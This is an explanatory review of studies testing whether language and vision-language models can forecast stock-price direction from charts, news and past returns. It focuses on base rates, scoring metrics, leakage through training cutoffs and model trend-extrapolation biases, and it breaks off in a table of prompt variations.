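# Can large language models forecast stock returns? Classification tests and what undermines them

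## Background: what is being forecast and how a forecast of direction is scored

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Their developers usually then train them to follow instructions. Since at least 2023, researchers have been asking LLMs to forecast stock prices. In the most common test, they give the model a price chart or some news from a past date, ask whether the price will rise or fall, and count how often the answer is right. Some tests show the chart to a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text.

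Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the forecast date is before the cutoff, the training data may include what the market did next, and a correct answer may come from memory.

### Returns, indices and why they are hard to predict

The return on a stock is the relative change in its price over some stretch of time, the horizon. With P(t) for the price on the forecast date and h for the horizon in trading days,

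r = (P(t+h) − P(t)) / P(t).

A stock that goes from 100 to 103 has returned 3%. A forecast of direction predicts only the sign of the return. Some researchers use the logarithm of the price ratio instead, which is nearly the same number for small moves and always has the same sign. The choice of price can matter more. Many tests use the closing price, but *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the day's average price weighted by trading volume. *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (Xu and Cohen, 2018) adjusts the closing price for dividends and splits, so that a payout to shareholders is not counted as a fall in price.

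A stock index summarizes many stocks in one number. The S&P 500 tracks about 500 large US companies and, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Explore new territories with greater confidence*, covers roughly 80% of the US market value available to investors. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Icons* explains that the index multiplies each company's share price by the number of shares the public can trade, adds up the results, and divides the total by a number called the divisor. The index provider adjusts the divisor whenever one company replaces another, so that the swap does not move the index. A total return version adds reinvested dividends, so it rises on a few days when the price index does not.

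Large companies count for more in such a sum. For example, an index of three stocks weighted 40%, 30% and 30% gains 0.6% if the first rises 3% and the other two fall 1% each. A model can therefore predict the index's direction correctly while being wrong about most of its stocks on the same day.

The CSI 300, which some papers call HS300, is the mainland Chinese counterpart. TrendForce's *CSI 300 Index* describes it as an index of the 300 largest and most liquid stocks on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, weighted by market value. It dates from 2005, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *A Balanced Approach to China A-Shares*.

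Competition among traders should make returns over short horizons close to unpredictable. If public information showed that a stock would be worth 3% more tomorrow, traders who noticed would buy it today until its price reflected the gain. Only news that nobody has yet would then be left to move the price tomorrow. Economists call this the efficient market hypothesis, and its best-known statement is a 1970 review by Eugene Fama. The "semi-strong" form covers all public information, which is the kind a researcher can put in a prompt.

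Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, asked LLMs to forecast the actual prices of 30 large stocks three days ahead. The results were roughly what the hypothesis predicts. The best of the five LLMs they list, when given news, had an average error of 2.61%, compared with 2.54% for repeating the last known price.

The direction of returns may still be partly predictable. Tan and colleagues argue that prices may take more than a day to absorb complicated news, which would give a careful reader time to find information that prices don't yet reflect. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether prices follow a random walk, and suggests that markets alternate between periods when they do and periods when they don't. Even in an efficient market, stocks tend to drift upward over the years because investors want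 payment for bearing risk, so someone who always says "up" will usually be right slightly more than half the time.

### Three questions that sound alike

Predicting stocks may mean forecasting whether the index will rise, forecasting which stocks will do better than others, or making forecasts that are profitable to trade on. Good results on one of these are weak evidence of good results on the others.

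A forecast of the index has one outcome per date. Zhang and Zhang recount an experiment by a wealth management firm in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and bet for or against the S&P 500. They got the direction right 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money and 16% went bust. Zhang and Zhang attribute the difficulty to the fact that the same headline can push prices either way. Investors welcome strong employment figures when inflation is fading, but are alarmed by them when they already fear higher interest rates.

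Picking stocks means comparing them with one another on the same date. The market's overall movement doesn't affect this comparison, so a model could pick stocks well without being able to predict the market's direction. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), models sorted individual stocks into likely outperformers and underperformers. Structured prompts brought their average accuracy to 57.9%, compared with an expected 50% for a random classifier.

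Many tests fall between the two. The model predicts whether the price of each stock in the S&P 500 or the CSI 300 will rise, which depends on both the market's move and the stock's own. In a month when nearly every stock falls, a model that always answers "down" scores well without distinguishing between stocks.

Profit depends on the size of the moves as well as their direction. Over ten days, a trader who gains 0.2% on each of six days and loses 0.5% on each of the other four has 60% accuracy but is down about 0.8%. Trading costs also reduce profit. In an example by Zhang and Zhang, a strategy that earns 0.30% a day returns about 113% over 252 trading days, but subtracting 0.10 percentage points a day for the difficulty of buying and selling thinly traded stocks lowers the total to about 65%. Rather than accuracy alone, they prefer to see profit and loss, the worst peak-to-trough loss and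 the Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its variability.

### A direction test from start to finish

The test in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual steps. It covers the constituent stocks of the CSI 300 and the S&P 500, not the indices themselves.

One study uses price data from January 2015 to July 2025 and a test window from January 2023 to January 2025. Its forecast dates are 30 days apart, chosen to suit a horizon of 30 trading days. More frequent dates would have produced nearly identical charts at a higher cost. The choice of stocks also needs care. Companies join the S&P 500 only once they are large enough, so a test that follows today's members back five years has partly picked companies that did well.

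For each stock and date, a program then drew two candlestick charts, one of daily prices and one of weekly prices. A candlestick chart shows each period's open, high, low and close as a single bar. Each chart had at most 50 bars, all from before the forecast date, with moving averages of the price overlaid and trading volume in a panel below. The header gave the stock's symbol and the date, which a model could match against its memory.

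Tests on news gather text at this stage instead. Tan and colleagues had an LLM search the web for events up to the forecast date. They kept an event only if two other LLM checkers agreed that it was real and on when it became public.

Hu and colleagues prompted the model to act as a stock trend analyst and examine the candles, moving averages and volume. They asked for a single number inside a "score" tag, giving the expected 30-day return from −0.5 (a loss of half) to 1.0 (a doubling). A positive number meant a rise, a negative number meant a fall, and 0.000 meant the trend was unclear. They also told the model to have no default positive bias.

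Models do not always follow the required format, so a parser has to find the answer. The study's parser looked first for the tag. If the model had given a range, the parser took the first number in it. If it found neither a tag nor a range, it scanned the whole reply for any decimal number between −0.5 and 1.0. This recovers some answers, but it can also pick up a number that isn't the answer.

The researchers used future data only at this stage, to compute the return that followed. The sign of that return is the label, and a forecast is correct when its sign matches the label.

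### Choices that move the result

A forecaster that always predicts "up" can score higher over longer horizons without any skill. As a rough approximation, if returns are independent from day to day and normally distributed, with a yearly average equal to half their yearly standard deviation, the price rises over 51.3% of single days, 56.8% of 30-day periods and 69% of years. Guo and colleagues pool eight horizons, from one trading day to 126, so their average combines tasks in which always predicting "up" would score differently.

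The time of day at which a forecast is made also matters. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, tested conventional statistical models, not LLMs, on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The models' inputs included the day's opening price, and they forecast whether the close would be above the previous day's close. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, was right 71.09% of the time in a test over the last 800 trading days of the data, compared with 52.57% for always forecasting "up". Much of this accuracy probably comes from the opening price. If the fund opens 1% above the previous close, part of the move being forecast has already happened, and someone who buys at the open cannot profit from that part. As Chen points out, this is a different task from forecasting before the trading day begins.

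Some tests add a third answer, "neutral", for returns close to zero. The width of this neutral band affects how well a model can score by always giving the same answer. Among the large stocks in Tan and colleagues' test, a band of ±0.5% holds 18% of cases and a band of ±2% holds 55%. With the wider band, a model that always answered "neutral" would be right 55% of the time. With the narrower one, about 40% of cases are rises and 42% are falls, so always answering "down" would score 42%, well above the 33% that they give for a random guess.

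Another version of the test used five classes, with boundaries that lowered the models' scores. For mid-sized stocks over three and six months, 73% of actual moves fell into the two extreme classes, which covered gains or losses of more than 15%. The models rarely chose those classes, and nearly all the proprietary ones scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Other researchers exclude small moves. Xu and Cohen removed every case between −0.5% and +0.55%, which was 38.72% of the total, and chose these thresholds to balance rises and falls almost exactly. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) uses nearly the same rule on the same data. The rule suits studies of which moves social media can explain, but it is flawed as a forecasting test because nobody knows on the forecast date whether tomorrow's move will be large enough to count.

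Guo and colleagues rely even more on known outcomes to select cases. Their main test keeps a task only if the evidence available at the time supports the move that later happened. Of 412 candidate tasks from March to June 2026, 130 passed. Each forecast is scored from 0 to 100. A forecast in the wrong direction gets zero, and one in the right direction gets more points the closer it is to the size of the move. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 38.6 on the selected tasks and 26.6 on all 412.

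Then there is the model that declines to answer. Say it abstains on 40 days out of 250 and is right on 115 of the remaining 210. Its accuracy is 54.8% if the abstentions drop out and 46% if they count as errors. Guo and colleagues count a forecast of exactly zero as wrong. Dropping the abstentions is defensible if the researcher also reports how many there were, as Chen does when he looks only at days on which one of his models, XGBoost, predicted a large move:

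| Smallest predicted move | Days that qualify | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| any | 799 | 58.4% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% |
| 1.0% | 154 | 72.7% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 90.0% |
| 3.0% | 5 | 100.0% |

The 100% at the bottom rests on five days.

Answers that the parser cannot read raise the same problem. Tan and colleagues exclude a model if more than a third of its outputs are invalid, so a model with 30% invalid outputs is still included. Models may also be tested on different cases for other reasons. In the CSI 300 results of Hu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 has 4,775 scored forecasts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 3,272 and Qwen has 2,386. Qwen's test period includes no strongly rising days, so its accuracy is hard to compare with the others'.

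### Scoring: an invented example

Take 250 trading days, on 135 of which the index rose. A model says "up" on 175 days and "down" on 75, and it is right on 130 days in all. These totals leave only one way to fill in the confusion matrix, the table that sets forecasts against outcomes:

| | Index rose | Index did not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model said "up" | 95 (true positives, TP) | 80 (false positives, FP) | 175 |
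| Model said "down" | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 35 (true negatives, TN) | 75 |
| Total | 135 | 115 | 250 |

Most of the usual metrics are ratios of these cells. The last column gives the result of saying "up" every day.

| Metric | Formula | Model | Always "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all forecasts that are right | (TP + TN) / total | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Precision: share of "up" calls that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 54.3% | 54.0% |
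| Recall: share of rises that the model caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 70.4% | 100% |
| Specificity: share of non-rises that it caught | TN / (TN + FP) | 30.4% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| F1: combines precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The index rose on 54% of days (the base rate), so always predicting "up" is 54% accurate. A model with 52% accuracy does better than a coin flip but worse than that constant guess. F1 is a poor measure here because it ignores true negatives, which are correct predictions of "down", and so rewards a model for predicting "up" often.

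The comparison with "always up" is a practical one: would you have done better by ignoring the model? It is a separate matter whether the model's calls have anything to do with the outcomes, and for that we need to know how often a forecaster without skill would be right if it said "up" as often as this model does. Write p for the share of actual rises and u for the share of "up" calls. If calls and outcomes are unrelated, the forecaster says "up" on a rising day with probability p·u, and "down" on a day without a rise with probability (1−p)(1−u). The two together are the chance agreement:

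a0 = p·u + (1−p)(1−u).

Here p is 135/250 = 0.54 and u is 175/250 = 0.70, so a0 = 0.378 + 0.138 = 0.516, or 129 days out of 250. The model was right on 130 days, only one more than expected from the frequency of its calls alone. Over 250 days, luck produces far larger gaps.

Two features of a0 help in reading published results. It is a weighted average of p and 1−p, so it can never exceed the better of the two constant guesses. A model that beats both "always up" and "always down" has therefore also beaten chance agreement, while the reverse need not hold, as the example shows. It also ties in with balanced accuracy, since

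accuracy − a0 = 4p(1−p) × (balanced accuracy − ½).

When rises and falls are about equally common, the factor 4p(1−p) is close to 1 and the two corrections give almost the same margin. In the example, both margins are 0.4 percentage points.

In the test by Guo and colleagues on S&P 500 stocks, three frontier models predicted gains on 69% to 70% of tasks, while 51% of the stocks rose. Random predictions made at those rates would be correct about 50.4% of the time. The models' directional accuracy was between 78% and 82%. But the tasks were selected using knowledge of the outcomes, and a simple momentum rule also reached 60% on them, so the base rate is not the right benchmark for these results.

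Accuracy scores a hesitant "up" the same as a confident one. If the model gives a probability f that the price will rise, the Brier score also reflects its confidence. It is the average of (f − o)², where o is 1 if the price rose and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 when the price rises and 0.49 when it doesn't. Saying 50% every day scores 0.25, and saying 54% every day in the example scores 0.248. With differences this small, a useful forecast is hard to detect from its score. Tan and colleagues use the Brier score for political and economic events but accuracy for stocks.

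The standard measure of how well a model ranks stocks is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation across stocks on one date between the forecasts and the returns that followed. Researchers compute it for each date and then average the results. A variant, the rank IC, correlates ranks instead of values, so that a few extreme stocks cannot dominate. Adding the same amount to every forecast leaves the IC unchanged, so a model that expects every stock to rise can have a good IC in a falling market. The IC therefore does not measure whether a model can forecast the direction of the index. IC values are small. In the test by Hu and colleagues, average ICs ran from about −0.02 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none.

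## Price charts: what models see and what they predict from it

Researchers were forecasting prices from pictures of charts before language models could accept images. They mostly used convolutional networks, image classifiers that learn from labeled examples. In *Interpretable image-based deep learning for price trend prediction in ETF markets*, Zhang, Zhao and Lin (2023) trained one on images of the previous 20 trading days to predict the direction of the next day's close. Some images were candlestick charts, and others were more abstract pictures computed from the same prices. The data came from three funds that track the S&P 500, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and the SSE 50 index of Shanghai stocks. After trading costs, the strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1.57 and 3.03. The network did about as well as models trained on numerical prices, and sometimes better. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu had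 earlier used simpler networks to predict stock trends from candlestick charts.

A network of this kind is trained on many charts paired with what happened next. A VLM in a direction test usually gets only the chart, a prompt and perhaps a few sample answers. Otherwise it relies on its general training data, which presumably include a lot of traders' commentary on charts.

### Seven models on the stocks of two indices

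Hu and colleagues tested seven commercial VLMs on the stocks in the CSI 300. They also tested two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the stocks in the S&P 500. The horizon was 30 trading days, or about six weeks, so the results are little evidence of how well the models can predict a stock's movement over the next day or week.

Each stock's daily chart covers about ten weeks and its weekly chart about a year. Bars are green for rises and red for falls. The model gets both charts because a stock can climb for a few weeks during a long decline. In one example, the daily chart pointed up, the weekly chart pointed down, and the stock fell over the next 30 days. The prompt contains sample answers such as 0.354 and −0.210, along with an instruction to connect the two charts.

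As a baseline, Hu and colleagues used XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It received features computed from the same price and volume history. They publish the counts of right and wrong calls for every model, and from these one can work out two benchmarks that they leave out, the best constant guess and the chance agreement:

| Model | Stocks | Forecasts | Accuracy | Best constant guess | Chance agreement |
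|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CSI 300 | 3,272 | 53.5% | 50.2% ("down") | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CSI 300 | 4,775 | 52.4% | 52.0% ("down") | 50.3% |
| Qwen | CSI 300 | 2,386 | 52.3% | 56.3% ("down") | 50.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CSI 300 | 4,775 | 51.5% | 52.0% ("down") | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CSI 300 | 4,775 | 51.2% | 52.0% ("down") | 50.1% |
| XGBoost | CSI 300 | 5,152 | 50.9% | 52.1% ("down") | 50.8% |
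| GPT-5 mini | CSI 300 | 4,775 | 49.6% | 52.0% ("down") | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | CSI 300 | 4,775 | 49.4% | 52.0% ("down") | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | S&P 500 | 8,468 | 51.4% | 53.7% ("up") | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | S&P 500 | 8,408 | 51.3% | 53.5% ("up") | 50.5% |

Seven of the nine VLM results are worse than a constant guess. On the S&P 500 stocks, always saying "up" would have beaten both Gemini models by more than two percentage points. Most of the VLM results exceed chance agreement, but usually by less than two points.

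Claude Haiku 4.5's results show how misleading the raw figures can be. Hu and colleagues call it the best-performing model when they present the confusion matrices, and suggest that its high precision suits cautious investors. Haiku predicted a rise in only 27% of cases. Its precision, the share of those predictions that were correct, was 49.0%, while 48.0% of all the stocks in its test rose. Claude Sonnet's precision was 55.2%.

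Sonnet is the clear exception in the table, beating the better constant guess by 3.3 points. But it made fewer forecasts than most of the others, on about 11 dates instead of 16, and stocks tend to rise and fall together on any one date. The margin is therefore less certain than it would be with 3,272 independent forecasts. All the models' accuracy depended heavily on whether the market was rising or falling. The charts also showed tickers and dates, which could have let the models recall the outcomes, but a comparison of two GPT-4o versions gave no sign that they did.

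Hu and colleagues also argue that the horizon in the prompt has too little effect on the models' forecasts. They report that the 30-day forecasts fit returns over the next 5 days better than returns over 30. Their example is Claude Sonnet, with an average IC of 0.047 for 5 days and 0.042 for 30. The difference is tiny, and the ratio of the average IC to its standard deviation across dates is higher for 30 days (0.258) than for 5 (0.236). The main table of ICs gives Sonnet's 5-day figures, so it's unclear which horizon the other models' entries refer to. A more direct test would be to ask the same model for a 5-day forecast and see whether its answer changed.

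### Do charts work better than tables?

Hu and colleagues compared VLMs given candlestick charts with XGBoost given numbers, so the model changed as well as the input. They state in their discussion that charts consistently outperform the same data in tables, but they never gave a VLM a table, and their results are mixed. Five of the seven VLMs were more accurate than XGBoost on the CSI 300 stocks, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini were less accurate. On average IC, only Claude Sonnet and Qwen were clearly ahead of XGBoost.

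Part of their case is that the VLMs had statistically significant ICs on more dates, which they take as a sign of stability. Haiku's IC was significant on 81% of dates, compared with 25% for XGBoost. But an IC can be significantly negative, meaning that the stocks the model preferred did worse. Haiku's average IC was about −0.01, so its IC must have been significantly negative on many dates. The published figures imply that the IC's standard deviation across dates was about 0.25 for Haiku and 0.10 for XGBoost. Haiku's performance was unstable, since it was strongly right on some dates and strongly wrong on others. In their conclusion, they instead describe XGBoost as more stable.

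*VISTA* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison. It gave a language model a stock's last 100 closing prices as text and asked for the next five, then gave a related vision model the same prices together with a line chart. The test covered five pairs of models and four large French stocks, using prices from 2014 to the start of 2020. The squared error was lower with the chart in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

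The cleanest comparison is for Gemma 3 27B, which was tested both with and without the image. Adding the chart reduced its squared error by 9% (BNP Paribas) to 59% (Capgemini). The other pairs differ in more than the image. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, uses a 7-billion-parameter language model from an older generation than Llama 3.1 8B, its text-only counterpart. Some evidence also suggests that the image itself matters. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scattered specks over the charts shown to DePlot, the model's squared error rose from 0.057 to 0.089 for the hotel company Accor but hardly changed for Capgemini.

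This is reasonable evidence that a chart helps these models continue a series of prices, but it is unclear whether it helps them forecast. The test measured error in the price level, not whether the predicted direction was right. It included ARIMA, a classical statistical forecast, but not the simple forecast of no change. Tan and colleagues found that repeating the last known price beat the best of their LLMs. A small language model continuing a list of 100 numbers can drift far from the last one, and a chart might prevent that without containing any information about future prices.

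Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues motivate their study with a price that runs 100, 102, 101, 100, 101, 102, 101, 100, 101, 100 over ten days. They say the chart lets the model recognize 101 as a "resistance" level, one that the price repeatedly reaches and fails to break. But the price was 102 on two of the ten days, so the explanation doesn't match the chart, even though it sounds convincing.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Stock Market Decision-Making* (2026) tested models without charts, on 150 stocks, 50 each from India, the United States and South Africa. The models received about three years of daily closing prices as text, with the dates and the name of the stock. They had to say whether to buy the stock, whether to sell or hold it, or which of two stocks to choose, over horizons of one month and three months. GPT-4.0, as the study calls it, was right 56% of the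 time, LLaMA-4 Scout 48% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 39%. Some questions had three possible answers, so 39% is not necessarily worse than guessing. All the outcomes fall in the first three months of 2025, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4.0 was better at the task or just gave answers that suited that quarter. Since none of the models saw a chart, the results also don't show whether charts or text work better.

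### Why accuracy doesn't show that a model reads the chart

Suppose a VLM did beat every constant guess on real charts. It might still be using very little of what is in them.

Technical analysts forecast from charts by looking for patterns such as the breakout, in which a price stays within a range for some time and then closes above it, ideally on high trading volume. The analyst expects the price to keep rising. By then it has usually been rising for a while, so a forecaster who knows nothing about breakouts and simply expects recent rises to continue will give the same answer on most breakout charts. The two forecasters will therefore be about as accurate as each other on those charts.

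Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, turns this into a theorem. Let ε be the share of charts on which the pattern reader and the trend follower disagree. In a test with m charts, the chance of encountering even one such chart is at most mε. If there are none, the two give identical answers throughout, and no score computed from those answers can tell them apart. Wang proves that any method of deciding which forecaster is which must have a worst-case error rate of at least

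(1 − mε) / 2.

With 100 charts and disagreement on one chart in a thousand, this is 45%, hardly better than flipping a coin.

The bound is informative only when the two forecasters very rarely disagree. For a test with 4,775 charts, the size of most of the CSI 300 tests, it reaches zero once they disagree on one chart in 4,775. They probably disagree more often than that on real charts, and Wang does not estimate ε for real markets. A researcher with a large test could look specifically at the charts on which the two should disagree. An overall accuracy of 53% is, by itself, compatible with either explanation.

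The alternative is to edit the last few bars of a real price history so that a breakout appears or disappears, leaving everything else unchanged. A model that reads patterns should change its forecast, and one that follows the trend should not. If the pattern reader's forecast moves in the right direction in a share ½ + δ of the pairs of original and edited charts, while the trend follower's moves randomly, then counting the correct moves over n pairs tells the two apart with an error rate of at most exp(−nδ²/2). For 351 pairs, the number used for most of the results, and δ = 0.2, this bound is about 0.1%.

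### Four controlled markets

A martingale is a series whose expected future value is always its current value, so its past contains no information about its direction. The benchmark is named after the first of its four artificial markets. In all four, the charts start from real price histories, but Wang controls the outcomes. The charts hide tickers, dates and actual price levels. A standard chart has 60 bars, and the model gives the probability of a rise over the next 5. It may abstain, and it names the parts of the chart it relied on.

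In the null market (M0), the chart has no predictive value. In one version, Wang scores each chart twice, once as if the price then rose and once as if it then fell, so the best answer is always 50%. If a model gives higher probabilities for charts that show a rise than for charts that show a fall, the difference must come from the model, because the outcomes are the same for both.

The second market (M1) uses the edited pairs. To turn a breakout into a failed one, for example, Wang lowers the final close until it is back inside the range and shrinks the last volume bar. The program edits the prices and volumes before it draws the chart, so no smudges or gray patches reveal the edit. The pairs test whether a model's response to candlesticks follows textbook rules when its output is presented as candlestick analysis, regardless of whether breakouts actually predict anything.

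M2 varies how the trend relates to the outcome. Rising charts tend to be followed by rises in one part and by falls in another, and in a third the trend doesn't help predict the outcome. A trend follower therefore does well in the first part and badly in the second. M3 places the same local pattern in a trending market, a sideways one and a very volatile one, where a sensible model would be less confident or abstain more often. The main findings on the VLMs come from the first three markets.

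To combine M0 and M1, Wang fits an equation to each model's answers. With p for the stated probability of a rise,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β_S·S + β_E·E + γ_prompt + γ_style + error.

S is the strength of the past trend, measured in standard deviations. E is the direction of the inserted pattern: +1 for a bullish pattern, −1 for a bearish one and 0 for none. The constant α measures the model's general leaning towards "up" or "down", and the two γ terms measure the effects of the prompt's wording and the style of the drawing. A model that only follows the trend has a positive β_S and a β_E of zero. A model that responds to the patterns in the textbook way has a positive β_E.

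| Model | Trend bias in M0 | Trend coefficient β_S | Evidence coefficient β_E | M1 pairs moved the right way | M2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.133 | 0.200 | −0.077 | 43.0% | 0.503 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.174 | 0.268 | −0.077 | 46.6% | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | 0.216 | −0.064 | 45.3% | 0.410 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.166 | 0.372 | −0.171 | 44.4% | 0.448 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.322 | 0.409 | 0.008 | 50.4% | 0.520 |
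| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.113 | 0.208 | −0.020 | 50.7% | 0.399 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.300 | 0.365 | 0.042 | 49.9% | 0.591 |

Trend bias is the average probability of a rise that a model gives the fifth of charts with the strongest upward trend, minus the average it gives the fifth with the weakest. It should be zero, but for Qwen it is 32 percentage points. Qwen's probabilities were on average 22 points away from 50%, which adds at least 0.05 to its Brier score in a market where answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

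All seven models have a clearly positive trend coefficient. For Claude Sonnet, a trend one standard deviation stronger raises the probability of a rise from 50% to about 59%, while a bullish pattern lowers it from 50% to about 46%. AUC measures how well a model separates rises from falls. It is the chance that a randomly chosen rise gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen fall, so random guessing scores 0.5. The M2 gap is a model's AUC when trends continue minus its AUC when they reverse. A model that scored 0.75 with continuing trends and 0.25 with reversing ones would have a gap of 0.5, and most of the models are near that.

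None of the models scored noticeably above 50% on the edited pairs, where an unchanged forecast counts as half right. The three open models at the bottom of the table gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86% to 96% of pairs. The commercial models changed their forecasts more often, but only 36% to 46% of those changes were in the textbook direction.

The negative response seems to arise because the models followed the last visible move. The most common inserted pattern is a failed breakout on low volume, in which the last bars go up although the textbook reading is bearish. On these charts, the models' predictions moved the right way in only 12% of pairs. So the commercial models do detect the edited bars, but they treat them as more trend. Editing the final close also slightly changes the total return over the chart, so the pairs don't perfectly separate trend from pattern.

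Wang tested whether the task is possible by training VLMs on the inserted patterns. The best one got 91% of the pairs right, but it had also learned to predict against the trend, with an M2 gap of −0.465. A better-calibrated version got 83% right with a gap close to zero. It is harder to rule out that the result is an artifact of the editing. A classifier can distinguish the M1 price histories from the M0 ones quite well (AUC 0.93), so there is something unusual about them. Giving more weight to the most natural-looking pairs did not improve the models' scores, but this corrects only for the features that Wang recorded.

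Swapping red and green in the charts changed the average probability by at most 0.005, so the models weren't simply counting green bars. Editing the parts of a chart that a model cited as evidence changed its answer about as much as editing other parts. This test was too small to exclude a modest difference for the commercial models, but large enough to show that there was practically none for the open ones. Changing the wording of the prompt shifted the left side of the equation by up to 0.92 for Qwen and 1.07 for InternVL, two of the open models. Both shifts are more than twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the trend.

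### Training a model on charts and outcomes

Wang trained VLMs on patterns whose outcomes were fixed in advance, but real outcomes are much noisier. *FinZero* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, used reinforcement learning to train a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, on real charts of cryptocurrencies and of stock indices from around the world. Training rewarded the model for predicting the right direction, following the format and reasoning at sufficient length. The model also gave a confidence score, which determined how strongly each answer affected the training.

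The trained model, FinZero, predicted the direction of the price correctly 58.9% of the time, averaged over three horizons. GPT-4o and the same small model before training both scored 52.8%, and a rule that extends the recent trend scored 50.7%. FinZero's accuracy was 62.1% in the third of cases where it was most confident, against 54.8% for GPT-4o in its own most confident third. Wang and colleagues describe this gap of about 7 percentage points as an improvement of about 13.5%, which is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy.

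Most of the gain comes from the longest horizon, 63 periods, where FinZero scored 65.9% and GPT-4o 51.1%. At 5 periods, GPT-4o led 56.2% to 54.5%. Indices rise over most long periods. The rough approximation that puts the share of rises at 56.8% for 30 days puts it at about 60% for 63 days. A model trained on outcomes can learn this and answer "up" more often at that horizon, while an untrained one has to guess how often to do so. Wang and colleagues don't give the base rates or the size and dates of the test set, so readers can't tell how much of the 65.9% comes from this. If the training charts came from the same years as the test charts, FinZero could also have learned which way markets went in those years.

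### What models make of past returns

Following the trend is a good method only if trends continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, compared GPT-4o's forecasts with what happened, first for individual stocks and then for the S&P 500.

Chen and colleagues took their stocks from 1,283 contests held in 2016 and 2017 on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected the stocks to do over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the ten stocks' returns in each of the previous 12 weeks, without company names, and had it rank the stocks in the same way. They then estimated how much each past week's return contributed to a stock's rank, where 10 was the top rank.

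GPT-4o ranked a stock 0.39 places higher for each additional percentage point of return in the latest week, but only 0.03 places higher for each additional point in the week before. The human contestants also favored recent winners, but less strongly, by 0.13 places for the latest week and 0.02 for the one before. GPT-4o's forecast for the next week largely repeated the latest week's ranking. When Chen and colleagues used the stocks' past ranks instead of their returns, the ranks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers, and nearly all of that came from the latest week.

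GPT-4o gave by far the most weight to the latest week's return, but that return had no significant relation to the next week's. Returns from the three weeks before it were negatively related to the next week's return, so stocks that had done well in those weeks tended to do worse. This fits extensive research on short-term reversals, although the relation was positive for some older weeks. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's forecasts can predict returns with the wrong sign, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it extrapolates. With 12 weeks of data, the negative relation between its rankings and later returns was not statistically significant. With 24 weeks, it was significant only after adjusting for company characteristics such as size and profitability.

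Chen and colleagues repeated the contests with candlestick charts of the same 12 weeks, each starting from a price of 100. GPT-4o still favored recent winners, but an extra percentage point of return in the latest week moved a stock up by only 0.06 places. Past weekly returns explained 2.4% of the variation in its rankings, compared with 35% when it had the numbers. They point out that weekly returns are hard to infer from daily bars. The remaining variation might come from other features of the charts or from GPT-4o misreading them. Either way, GPT-4o ranked the stocks quite differently when it saw the same weeks as charts instead of numbers.

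For the index, they gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's returns over the previous 12 months and asked whether the market would go up, go down or stay about the same over the next six months. They did this for 438 months between 1987 and 2024, scoring the answers as 1, −1 and 0. A return one percentage point higher in the latest month raised the answer by 0.09 on average, and earlier months had smaller but still positive effects. Together, the 12 returns explained 69% of the variation in the answers, but about 1% of the variation in what the index did over the next six months. The index's past returns were therefore uninformative, whereas the stocks had reversed. GPT-4o's answers had correlations of between 0.67 and 0.74 with those of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

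GPT-4o hardly adjusted its forecasts even when past returns did contain useful information about future ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented return series that had a known correlation between one month and the next. At a correlation of 0.9, a month one point above average implies that the next six months together will be about 4.2 points above average. At −0.9, good and bad months alternate, and the same month implies a total about 0.2 points below average. Yet GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest month was 6.6 in one case and 5.9 in the other. GPT-4o also extrapolated in almost the same way when the prompt for the stock contests described the returns as changes in companies' cash flows.

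Changing the instructions helped a little. The coefficient on the index's latest monthly return was 9.17 with the original prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Coefficient on the latest month |
|---|---|
| None | 9.17 |
| Think step by step | 9.06 |
| Choose an appropriate model for the data | 7.61 |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 |
| Summary of research on extrapolation, with advice to consider a reversal | 6.21 |

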